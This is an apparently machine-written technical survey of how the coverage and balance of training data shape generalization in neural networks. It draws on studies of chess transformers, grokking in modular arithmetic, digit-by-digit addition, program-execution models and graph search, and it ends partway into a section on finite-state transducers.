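A network that receives the board itself doesn't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves, so its knowledge of the rules can be tested separately. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions from Lichess games. For each position, the target was the move that Stockfish rated best. The training data therefore covered a great many positions but only one action in each.

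The training data excluded every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than at the start, or two bishops on squares of the same color. Both can arise when a pawn promotes. The network was then tested on such positions and on stranger ones, including some from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. The most extreme boards had up to 15 white knights, although a real game allows at most ten.

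| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colored bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-colored bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
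| Boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's quality of play fell far more than its rate of legal moves. On the boards crowded with knights, nine in ten of its moves were legal, but its agreement with Stockfish was probably little better than chance, given how many legal moves such boards offer. The low agreement in Chess960 is less serious, because many opening moves are about equally good. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time.

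All the illegal moves on the unusual puzzles involved pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose their own king to check. There were only 4 such moves in the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

Expert moves can evidently teach most of the rules when a network sees the board and trains on hundreds of millions of positions. An error rate of 3% or 4% would still put an illegal move in most games if it persisted. In complete Chess960 games, 99.4% of the network's moves were legal, so if errors were independent, it would have roughly a 23% chance of making at least one illegal move in 40. Mészáros and colleagues didn't train a network on random positions or search for positions that would make theirs fail.

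Strategy also transferred unevenly in full games. In a six-player tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of a related engine, although 96% of its moves were legal. Black wins at Horde by capturing every pawn, which is never the goal in ordinary chess. The network won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of its 250 as White.

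### What purposeful games add

Random games contain no information about which legal moves are good, because a good move is as likely to be played as a bad one. A network trained only to predict such games would not learn to play well, however many it was trained on. Human games do contain information about which moves are good, even when the players are weak.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks with 50 million weights on Lichess games and excluded players above a rating limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data, when they nearly always played their most probable move. The network limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

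The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose three weak players each find the best move half of the time and make different mistakes the rest of the time. The best move is then the most common one in their games, and a network that always plays the most common move will make fewer mistakes than any of them. A network that sampled moves in proportion to their frequency would repeat the players' mistakes.

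The network limited to 1000 matched Stockfish's best move 29.6% of the time when it always played its top choice, up from 22.6% when it sampled. The change raised its chance of winning after a move by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues think a few such positions decide many games.

The vote works only if players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Choices varied most in the games limited to a rating of 1000 and least in those limited to 1500, which may be why the network trained on the 1500 games gained nothing. The measure covers mainly openings and some endgames, since almost every position in the middle of a game occurs only once.

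## Arithmetic and the choice of training problems

It is easy to calculate exactly what share of the arithmetic problems of a given size a training set contains, which is impossible for chess because nobody can list every position. If leading zeros are allowed, there are exactly a million ways to add two three-digit numbers. A program can list them all, train a network on any chosen share and test it on the rest. Each problem also has a single right answer, so arithmetic has no equivalent of the legal chess moves that strong players avoid.

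### The share of pairs seen

Modular addition works like a clock, where the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. With a modulus of 113, there are 113², or 12,769, ordered pairs to add. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

A network could store the answer to each training pair separately or learn the rule. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that withheld pairs distinguish the two because they are not close to the training pairs in any straightforward sense, so there is no particular reason to expect a network that only stored answers to get them right.

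In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of all divisions modulo 97. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do the same on the withheld problems. They called this delayed generalization "grokking". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) measures the delay as the ratio of the two times, about 1,000 here.

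In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) varied the share of pairs used for training on addition modulo 113.

| Share of pairs in training | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | about 1,300 or 2,600 | Memorizes, and does not generalize within 40,000 passes through the data |
| 30% to 50% | about 3,800 to 6,400 | Memorizes first and generalizes later |
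| 60% or more | at least 7,700 | Generalizes without a delay |

Near the lower limit, small changes in the share of problems used for training have a large effect on how long a model takes to generalize. Power and colleagues trained models to combine rearrangements of five items, using 25% to 30% of the problems. In that range, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by five to eight.

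Whether a network generalizes depends on more than the number of training pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that, with a modulus of 401, networks trained on 10% of the possible pairs never generalized, while those trained on 20% generalized immediately. That 10% is about 16,000 pairs, more than the total number of pairs for a modulus of 113.

Networks do seem to need a smaller share of the table as it grows. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proves for a simple two-layer network that about M log M random pairs are enough to keep the general solution stable, where M is the modulus. Since the table has M² pairs, the required share is proportional to (log M)/M. Raising M from 113 to 401 should cut that share from 20–30% to about 7–11%. Nanda and colleagues' threshold for 401 lay between 10% and 20%, so the prediction is only roughly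 right for their networks. Tian's experiments matched the predicted curve more closely.

The training procedure also affects how much data a network needs. Weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives Power and colleagues tried. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized without weight decay or another form of regularization. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, trained networks on 20% of the pairs for a modulus of 113. The networks generalized when trained partly with Muon, a newer optimizer, but not when trained entirely with the common optimizer AdamW.

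Weight decay helps explain why training on a larger share of the pairs favors the rule. As in the regression experiments, the penalty for memorizing grows with the data, while the penalty for the rule does not. In Tian's analysis, the rule needs at most 2M − 2 hidden units for a modulus of M, or 224 when M is 113, while a network with one unit per pair would need 12,769. Tian also recounts a finding from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that a network that has generalized can return to memorizing if training continues on a smaller dataset.

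However, training on a large share of the problems does not guarantee success. Power and colleagues' networks never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the problems.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks place each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and add two numbers by combining their rotations.

Take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7. Five is 5/7 of a turn and four is 4/7, which makes 9/7 in total, the same position as 2/7. The network gives each candidate answer c a score of

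cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

where k is the frequency, or the number of turns that a full count from 0 to 7 makes. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. The network obtains the combined rotation from products, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
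| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbors. Adding a second frequency widens the gap to 1.6. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is large, because with a modulus of 113 and k = 1 the gap would be only 0.0015. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

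The network builds this method long before its test accuracy improves. In the main run, which trained on 30% of the pairs, it memorized the training data during the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually developed the rotation method until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on withheld pairs stayed low. After that, weight decay removed most of what the network had memorized, and test accuracy rose sharply.

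Every network that generalized under weight decay used some version of this method, although the frequencies differed. Networks other than transformers can use it too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found delayed generalization and the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates images of the answers.

### How a lookup table can score 100%

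In August 2026, Janati and colleagues warned that a common test for the rotation method can give a false positive. In this test, researchers keep only the parts of a network's activations that depend on a + b, then measure accuracy. Janati and colleagues proved that keeping all of these parts is the same as averaging the activations over all pairs (a, b) with the same sum.

A lookup table with 30% of the pairs for a modulus of 113 gives the right answer for those pairs and outputs nothing for the others. Each sum has 113 pairs, about 34 of them in the table. Averaging the outputs over all 113 gives the right answer a small positive score and every other answer a score of zero. The filtered table therefore reaches 100% accuracy on all pairs, including the 70% it doesn't contain, because the filter itself groups the pairs by their sum.

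Evidence besides this kind of filtering supports the rotation method. Nanda and colleagues' network answered withheld pairs correctly without any filter. When they removed the five frequencies and left everything else, its accuracy fell to chance. A complete lookup table would spread its answers over all 56 frequencies, so losing five should hardly affect it.

Low accuracy can be misleading too. Janati and colleagues examined five networks that had generalized before a single update to the output layer cut their test accuracy to between 1% and 66%. New output layers, fitted only to training pairs, recovered at least 98% of the withheld answers, so the rest of each network still contained most of the information.

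### Learning the highest digit first

In ordinary addition, people start with the units, because each carry moves to the next higher place. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers on a million sums of four random numbers from 0 to 999, written digit by digit. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, even when they had to write the units first. Larger networks, including a pretrained one with a billion weights, learned the digits in the same order.

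Zhao and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data. A large hundreds digit in one of the numbers makes a large thousands digit in the total more likely. But the units digit of the total is statistically independent of any single input digit, because the other numbers' random units digits make every outcome equally likely.

Knowing whether a column carries helps predict that column's digit in the total. Suppose one of two units digits is 1 and the other is unknown. The total could end in any digit, but if the column carries, the unknown digit must be 9 and the total must end in 0. A network that has partly learned the higher digits therefore has information about the carries, which makes the next lower digit easier to learn.

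An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They kept all the problems and answers the same but stopped counting errors on the thousands digit in the loss. The networks, which wrote the units digit first, failed to learn the other three digits, with error rates near the 90% expected from guessing. The data still contained everything needed to work out those digits, so a lack of coverage did not cause the failure.

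Learning in an unusual order doesn't necessarily produce a bad method. Zhao and colleagues selected networks that scored above 97% on ordinary problems and tested them on three unusual kinds of problem. The second column of the table is calculated from the uniform distribution of the training problems.

| Numbers added | Share of random problems with the largest possible carry in every column | Accuracy on those problems | Accuracy when the numbers share their first two digits | Accuracy when the total is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 |
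|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 98.03% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 99.48% | 99.15% | 97.22% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 95.17% | 97.07% | 95.25% |

Accuracy on the hardest carries falls as they become rarer in training, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. Four random numbers share their first two digits only about once in a million problems, and the network still got 97% of these right, perhaps because the carries they need also appear in other problems. Totals near a multiple of 1,000 are more common but harder. This would make sense if the network starts with a rough estimate, because a small error near these totals can change every digit, as between 1,999 and 2,001.

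### What uniform sampling leaves out

Comparing two numbers shows more clearly how random problems can miss part of a rule. The rule is to compare the first digits, move to the next digits if they are equal, and so on. If both numbers are drawn uniformly from 1000 to 9999, the first digit settles eight out of nine comparisons. The chance that the first three digits all match is

1/9 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/900

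and in a tenth of those cases the numbers are identical. The last digit therefore decides only one comparison in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues' training sets for this task had 45,000 examples, so a uniform one would contain about 45 such cases and five identical pairs. A network that ignored the last digit and guessed would still be right more than 99.9% of the time.

The balanced sampling method divides the examples equally among five groups, in which the two numbers share at least their first zero, one, two, three or four digits. The last digit then decides 20% of comparisons, 200 times as many as before. Both methods draw from the same possible pairs, so they differ only in how often each case appears.

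Zhao and colleagues measured how much uniform sampling hurts performance on a related task, sorting four numbers. A network trained on uniform numbers from 0 to 9999 soon reached perfect accuracy on similar problems. But when the four numbers differed only in their last digit, it put those digits in the right order only about 70% of the time. When the numbers had one, two, three and four digits respectively, its accuracy stayed below 10%. Uniform sampling produces that combination of lengths about once in 57,000 problems, or roughly twice in a training set of 100,000. Randomly drawn graphs can have a similar imbalance.

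Balanced data did not remove every error. For sorting, Zhao and colleagues balanced both the lengths of the numbers and how many leading digits they shared. The network had a 1.7% error rate on similar problems, but it sometimes combined pieces of two inputs into a number that was not in the list. It did this in 6.6% of tests where two digits implied opposite orders, compared with 3.6% where they agreed. In 6589 and 6682, for example, the second digit makes the first number smaller, but the last digit would make it larger. The network had learned to compare each digit but did not always give priority to the earlier one.

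### Heuristics in large language models

Large language models are trained on arithmetic in a wide variety of text, but the four models that Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* did not learn a single method for it. The models were two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for the model to answer most of the problems tested.

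Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, and the answer that fits the most patterns, 158, gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Using an automatic procedure, they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. In one model, Pythia-6.9B, they also found that the heuristics already explained most of its arithmetic early in training.

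They tested the mechanism by switching off the neurons for one heuristic at a time. However, the problems were short, with operands and answers that each fit in a single token. In the smaller Llama model, this limits them to numbers up to 1,000.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) later found a more organized division of labor, in which one mechanism estimates the size of a sum and another computes its last digit. Together, these can give the exact answer. For example, a sum that lies between 154 and 163 and ends in 8 must be 158. The rotation method for modular addition also combines several partial clues, so the boundary between a set of heuristics and an algorithm isn't sharp.

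Nobody has trained such models on different collections of text to find out why they add this way, but some reasons are likely. Text that covers many subjects doesn't necessarily cover the addition table, and ordinary text probably contains some sums far more often than others. Arithmetic also makes up a tiny part of the loss on general text, and each heuristic lowers that loss a little as soon as the model learns it, even without a complete method. Finally, when a model reads 226 as one token, it doesn't receive the separate digits that column addition requires.

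### When more examples slow learning

Adding examples can also make a network learn a rule later. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, May 2026) trained small transformers on the Needleman–Wunsch method, which aligns two strings, such as pieces of DNA, by filling in a grid of scores. Each cell takes the highest of three options: the score diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the letters match or minus 4 if they don't; the score above minus 5; or the score to the left minus 5. If the letters match in the first cell, the options are 5, −10 and −10, so the score is 5.

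The strings had five letters each, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole six-by-six grid was right. The training sets used by So and colleagues ranged from 200 to 100,000 examples. The networks needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new strings when the training set was of intermediate size. With more examples, they still learned the rule but needed more updates. On three-digit multiplication, learning sped up as the training set grew and then leveled off. But when the networks had to write out the intermediate steps, larger training sets did slow learning.

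To find out why, So and colleagues used a simpler rule called Rule 90, which updates a row of zeros and ones by setting each cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1, and to 0 otherwise. In uniformly random rows, knowing only one neighbor doesn't help predict the result, so a network's predictions can't improve until it combines both.

Small samples contain accidental patterns that provide a starting point. The share of ones in a given cell typically differs from one half by about 1.1 percentage points with 2,000 random rows, but by only 0.2 points with 50,000. If a cell is 1 slightly too often, its neighbor's value becomes a weak clue to the result.

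So and colleagues then created such patterns deliberately by training on 20-cell rows with 13 to 15 ones. In these rows, about 70% of cells are 1, and when a cell's left neighbor is 1, the result is 1 only about 30% of the time. This training data covered fewer of the possible rows, but at the larger dataset sizes, networks learned from it in substantially fewer updates, as measured on unbiased rows.

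This appears to conflict with Kawata and colleagues' copying task, in which data that weakened a shortcut helped the network learn the rule. One possible explanation is that the copying shortcut gives the correct answer on every training example, so the network can fit the data without learning the rule. A small bias in Rule 90 leaves most of the loss, and the network can reduce the rest only by learning more of the rule. The thousands digit in Zhao and colleagues' experiment similarly gave the networks a starting point for learning the lower digits.

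So and colleagues did not measure these patterns in the string-alignment task, so it isn't clear that the patterns cause the slowdown there. Their averages leave out runs that failed to reach the required accuracy within 50,000 updates. The result is about how fast models learn and doesn't show that smaller datasets produce more reliable rules.

### Missing combinations and longer problems

In most of these experiments, the withheld problems were chosen at random. Generalizing is much harder when training omits a whole category. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that multiplies two inputs, each 1 or −1. The training data omit the case where both are −1. The formula x + y − 1 gives the right answer in the other three cases, but in the missing one it gives −3 instead of 1. On a task of this kind, ordinary transformers got every familiar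 case right and every unfamiliar one wrong.

Ma and colleagues corrected this by changing the network instead of the data. They added an adjustable mask that directs attention to the inputs the rule combines, and accuracy on the unfamiliar cases rose to 100%. A mask that lined up matching digits also reduced the data needed for ordinary addition. When the network was trained on 4,000 of the million three-digit problems, the mask raised accuracy on the rest from 1% to 60%, though results varied widely between runs.

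Longer problems are another category missing from the training data. Adding more three-digit problems can't help, because even the full set of one million contains no evidence about a fourth column. The network may even have no trained representation of the extra positions, as with the chess networks that broke down after half-move 150.

Training on a range of lengths helps only if the sample includes enough examples of each length. Numbers drawn uniformly below 10⁴⁰ almost all have close to 40 digits, and only one in 100,000 has 35 or fewer. For their multiplication experiments, Zhao and colleagues therefore chose each number's length first, with every length from 1 to 40 equally likely, and then its digits. This covers all lengths up to 40 but provides no examples with 41 digits. Fixed attention masks can help a network apply an arithmetic rule to longer inputs, according to work by Duan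 and colleagues (2024) that Ma and colleagues cite.

Another way to lengthen a problem is to add steps. Zhao and colleagues added one to six more purchases to each of 50 arithmetic word problems. All ten language models they tested became less accurate as the problems grew, often because they left out a term or counted one twice. The models were small and from 2024, with at most nine billion weights, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

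## Program execution and graph search

A computer program is a calculation with many steps. Its state consists of the values of its variables and the next line to run, and running a line is a transition. Random programs are as easy to generate as random sums, but they can miss much of the state space.

### Random programs without choices

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, each of which moved the robot forward, turned it left or right, or made it put down or pick up a marker. They ran every program on five random grids. Each training sequence contained the five grids before and after the run, followed by the program. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights to predict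 these sequences, then tested whether it could write a working program for five new pairs of before-and-after grids.

The sequences never show the grid partway through a run. To test whether the network represented these hidden states, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for three facts after each command it generated: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

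For the first half of training, the network generated repetitive programs and got about 10% of the tests right. At one point it answered every test with nine "pick up marker" commands. Its programs then became more varied, and in the last quarter of training its accuracy rose from 25% to 92%. The probes' accuracy also rose. Earlier probe scores mean little, because the state is easy to predict when a network keeps generating the same program.

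A probe could also score well if the activations held only a list of the commands so far, because the probe could learn to run the commands itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean, reran the same programs, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. A probe that runs the commands itself should do about equally well with any set of meanings. The table gives the combined accuracy on the three facts, in percent.

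| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The true meanings gave the best score every time, so the network had evidently computed some of the robot's state itself, though how much is hard to say. The last column probably overstates the network's share, because the changed language makes the state harder for any probe to predict. Every command in it turns or moves the robot, while two of the five commands in the true language do neither. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but a probe can often get the mirrored position from the real one, so that column probably understates the network's share.

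Every training program had at least six commands, but the probes could also read the state after one to five. The strongest probe got the direction right 87% to 89% of the time at those points. Jin and Rinard conclude that the network inferred these states rather than just recalling them. Although the shorter programs were new, the states they produced may have appeared in training. A left turn followed by a right turn changes nothing, so a six-command program can end in the same state as a four-command one. The linear probe's results also suggest some recall, since its accuracy on direction jumped from 52% after five commands to 60% after six, the shortest length for which the training data show results.

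If the five program lengths were equally common, the data would include nearly all of the 15,625 possible six-command programs, but only about 1% of the 9.8 million with ten commands. A larger gap is that no program has a loop or a branch. Every command runs once, in order, on every grid, so no run lasts longer than ten steps. A wall can stop the robot from moving, but it can't change which command comes next.

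### Branches, paths and states

Software testers measure how thoroughly a set of runs exercises a program in several ways. Full branch coverage means every outcome of every decision occurs in at least one run. Full path coverage means the runs include every possible route through the program. A program with ten independent yes-or-no decisions in a row has 20 branches, and two runs can cover them all, one with "yes" throughout and the other with "no". But it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. A loop that makes one yes-or-no decision in each of ten repetitions also has 1,024 paths.

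Even full path coverage can miss important states. A function that divides one number by another has only one path, and a test that divides 6 by 2 covers that path but doesn't show what happens when the divisor is zero.

Code written by people probably reaches only a small part of its possible states, because its variables depend on one another. Suppose a price and a quantity each range from 1 to 100, and a third variable holds their product. If the third variable could take any value from 1 to 10,000 independently, there would be 100 million combinations, but only 10,000 can occur. The programmer's tests may cover just a few of those, mostly typical ones.

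One remedy is to generate both the programs and their inputs. For *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) created 50,000 random Karel programs with loops and branches. They ran each program from ten random starting states and checked that the runs took every branch. Some kinds of program and grid may still be rare.

Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, found that imbalanced training data can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on other kinds of input. They trained an existing type of network to write Karel programs, including ones with loops and branches, from pairs of input and output grids. It solved 73.5% of ordinary test problems. When they kept the test programs but drew new grids that varied more evenly in size, walls and markers, accuracy fell to 27.9%. On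 grids with markers in 85% of the cells, most holding eight or nine, accuracy was 0.04%. A network trained on the same programs with evenly varied grids reached 69% on those crowded grids.

The mix of programs in the training data also affected accuracy. Nested loops were rare in training, and the original network solved only 0.6% of problems that needed them. More surprisingly, it often failed on very simple programs. It solved 99% of the test problems whose programs had no loops or branches, but when Shin and colleagues drew such programs from all possible command sequences, it solved 73% of those with eight commands and 16% of those with one. The 16% figure comes from only 50 problems, but accuracy rose steadily with length. The training programs all had at least two commands, including at least one "move", which probably explains part of the gap.

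*Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) reports that training on Shin and colleagues' more evenly distributed data removed nearly all of these drops in accuracy. It reports the same result for a method that searches for the data that is hardest for a network.

### A shortcut that outlasts the rule

Balancing the training data does not always remove a shortcut. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs that only assign values to variables. A short example is "a = 3, b = a, k = 8, c = b", followed by a question about the value of c. Finding the answer takes three steps, from c to b, b to a, and a to 3. The programs in the study had 16 assignments and needed one to four steps.

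In early experiments with simpler ways of generating programs, networks relied on shortcuts, such as outputting the value of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore generated programs that were likely to contain several long chains, and balanced the number of steps that the questions required.

The network still learned a shortcut first. After about 1,200 training steps, its accuracy jumped from 12% to 56%, mainly because it answered with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. Long chains tend to start early in a program, so this answer is often correct. Much later in training, the network learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

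However, the final network still usually used the first-line shortcut: when the answer was on the first line, it copied the answer to the end of the program in an early layer, without following the chain. This did not reduce accuracy on programs of the usual length. But when Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines, accuracy on first-line answers fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. When the answer was further down, the network stayed accurate at every length, and it could follow chains of up to 13 steps. The training data made the network learn the rule, but because the training programs were all the same length, training never penalized the shortcut.

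The network would also fail a strict test of its internal state, because linear probes recovered at most 31% of the variables' values and 9% of complete program states. Swapping activations between programs showed that the values pass from line to line along the chain. A network can apparently follow the rule without storing the whole state in one place.

### Training on execution traces

Another way to widen coverage is to train a network on execution traces, which list each line of a program as it runs, together with the values of the variables. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) trained Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion weights, on data that included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The team generated inputs for these functions with another language model and by fuzzing, which tries large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It also traced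 the tests of real software projects and a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to programming contests.

To measure what the traces contribute, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models with and without them. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, and at finding an input that produces a given output from 45.8% to 51.5%. The models solved about the same share of real software problems without traces (18.6%) as with them (18.4%). The comparison can't isolate the effect of coverage, because traces also give the models intermediate states to predict.

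In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tested Code World Model on unfamiliar combinations of functions, each applied to the result of the one before. On non-string data, such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 five-function combinations right. On strings, it got 75% of two-function combinations right but only 25% of five-function combinations. Its average accuracy on the individual string functions was 95.3%, so if errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the five-function combinations right.

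Rahmani blames tokenization, the division of text into fragments. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but inside a longer string they can end up in different tokens, which makes them hard to find. Coverage may also contribute, since repeated slicing, rotating and joining produces odd strings that ordinary programs seldom contain. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

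Rahmani also tested long runs, with programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, but mostly because it miscopied the next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, the model got 90% of the final states right after 128 steps. If errors are independent, that is an error rate of less than 0.1% per step.

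The task is easier than it sounds because the trace shows the full state after every step, so the model only has to apply one line to it. Transformers do worse when traces show the state less often. Rahmani reports that *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that linear recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one token to the next, handle these gaps better.

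Other studies that Rahmani cites found mixed benefits from training on traces. In one, traces of human-written functions could worsen performance, possibly because the models learned the format of the traces instead of how programs run.

### Why random graphs rarely need a long search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) compares training sets more cleanly than any of these program studies. Its task uses a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way links that never form a loop. The network reads the links in random order, along with a start vertex and a goal vertex, and has to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

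The difficulty of a graph search depends on how far ahead the network must look. If two links leave the start and one leads straight to a dead end, the network can rule that one out by looking one step ahead, however distant the goal is. The search is long only if both the path to the goal and the wrong path are long.

Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on graphs of up to 41 vertices. Each network received 883 million freshly generated examples of one of three kinds:

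- Naive random graphs link each new vertex to between one and four randomly chosen earlier ones.
- Star graphs have several chains of equal length leading out from the start, with the goal at the end of one.
- Balanced graphs make every search length equally common. Wrong branches are at least as long as the right one, and extra links keep the start from standing out.

The naive method can produce any loop-free graph in which no vertex has more than four incoming links, so in principle it can produce any balanced graph with the same limit. But most of its graphs need a search of only one or two steps, and longer searches become exponentially rarer. If each additional step made a search ten times rarer, a ten-step search would be a billion times rarer than a one-step search, and 883 million examples would include about one ten-step search. Saparov and colleagues sampled 10 million naive graphs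 and describe searches of more than six steps as astronomically unlikely.

The network trained on naive graphs did poorly on long searches, including five-step ones, which occurred in its training data. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. The one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types of graph. The networks had the same design and number of training examples, so neither model size nor dataset size can explain the difference.

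Random data can therefore include very few cases where a shortcut fails. In random graphs, for example, a model that looks only a step or two ahead will seldom go wrong. Uniformly drawn number pairs have the same weakness, but random taxi routes include more of these cases because they often turn away from the destination.

### Merging paths

Saparov and colleagues changed the balanced network's attention weights one at a time and traced which changes affected the answer. They found that the network searches from all vertices at once. At each vertex, it stores a set of other vertices reachable from it, and each layer can merge this set with the set stored at a vertex on its boundary.

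For example, a graph might have five vertices in a row, with links from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The table shows the set stored at each vertex if every merge is as large as possible.

| Vertex | First merge | Second merge | Third merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E |
| B | B, C | B, C, D | B, C, D, E |
| C | C, D | C, D, E | C, D, E |
| D | D, E | D, E | D, E |
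| E | E | E | E |

In the third merge, A combines its own set with the one at C, which already includes E. The reach from A doubles each time, from one step to two and then four. If the goal is E, the network should choose B as the next vertex, because B's set contains E. If A also linked to a dead end, the dead end's set would not contain E. Saparov and colleagues found this kind of merging in almost all the examples they examined from trained networks, but not in an untrained one.

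Doubling the search distance at each layer should let a few layers search a long way. Yet a network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could manage only 13 or 14, even though its training graphs were balanced. Its merges were often smaller than they could have been. It had more layers than it needed for 12 steps, so larger merges would not have lowered its training loss.

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) reports a different method in two-layer transformers that learned to write out shortest paths in graphs of up to ten vertices with two-way links. The training set had about a million examples, sampled as evenly as possible by path length and graph size. One network reached 99.4% accuracy on new graphs, but Cohen and colleagues found no sign that it used a standard search algorithm. It seemed to assign coordinates to each link, giving nearby links similar coordinates,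 and to move step by step towards the goal. When the researchers programmed this method directly, it solved 99.3% of the test problems.

The method is approximate, and the networks tended to err when other paths were almost as short as the best one. Broad data can evidently lead to a good approximation instead of an exact rule. Depth may be one reason the two studies differ, since two layers allow little repeated merging.

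### Larger graphs

Balanced data were not enough for larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starts for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero. Larger networks did not learn the task more reliably on graphs of up to 31 vertices.

The task became easier when the networks searched one step at a time, with the vertices visited so far in their input, and three layers were then enough. But learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn to search robustly through standard training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small networks, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

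The balanced data may be part of the difficulty. Networks trained by So and colleagues learned Rule 90 faster when the data contained weak clues to the answer, and balancing the graphs removes many such clues. Saparov and colleagues suggest one possible remedy, a curriculum that moves from easier examples to harder ones.

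## Grammar induction and how often each transition is seen

Grammar induction is learning a language's rules from examples. In small artificial languages, as in arithmetic, researchers can measure coverage exactly. They can list every state and transition, generate training strings from the language, and count how many strings use each transition.

### Transducers and the 400-example threshold

A finite-state transducer is an automaton whose table gives an output as well as a next state for each state and input symbol. The two-state transducer below changes the first letter of any string to "a" and copies the rest, so "bab" becomes "aab".

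| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | a | Later |
| Start | b | a | Later |
| Later | a | a | Later |
| Later | b | b | Later |

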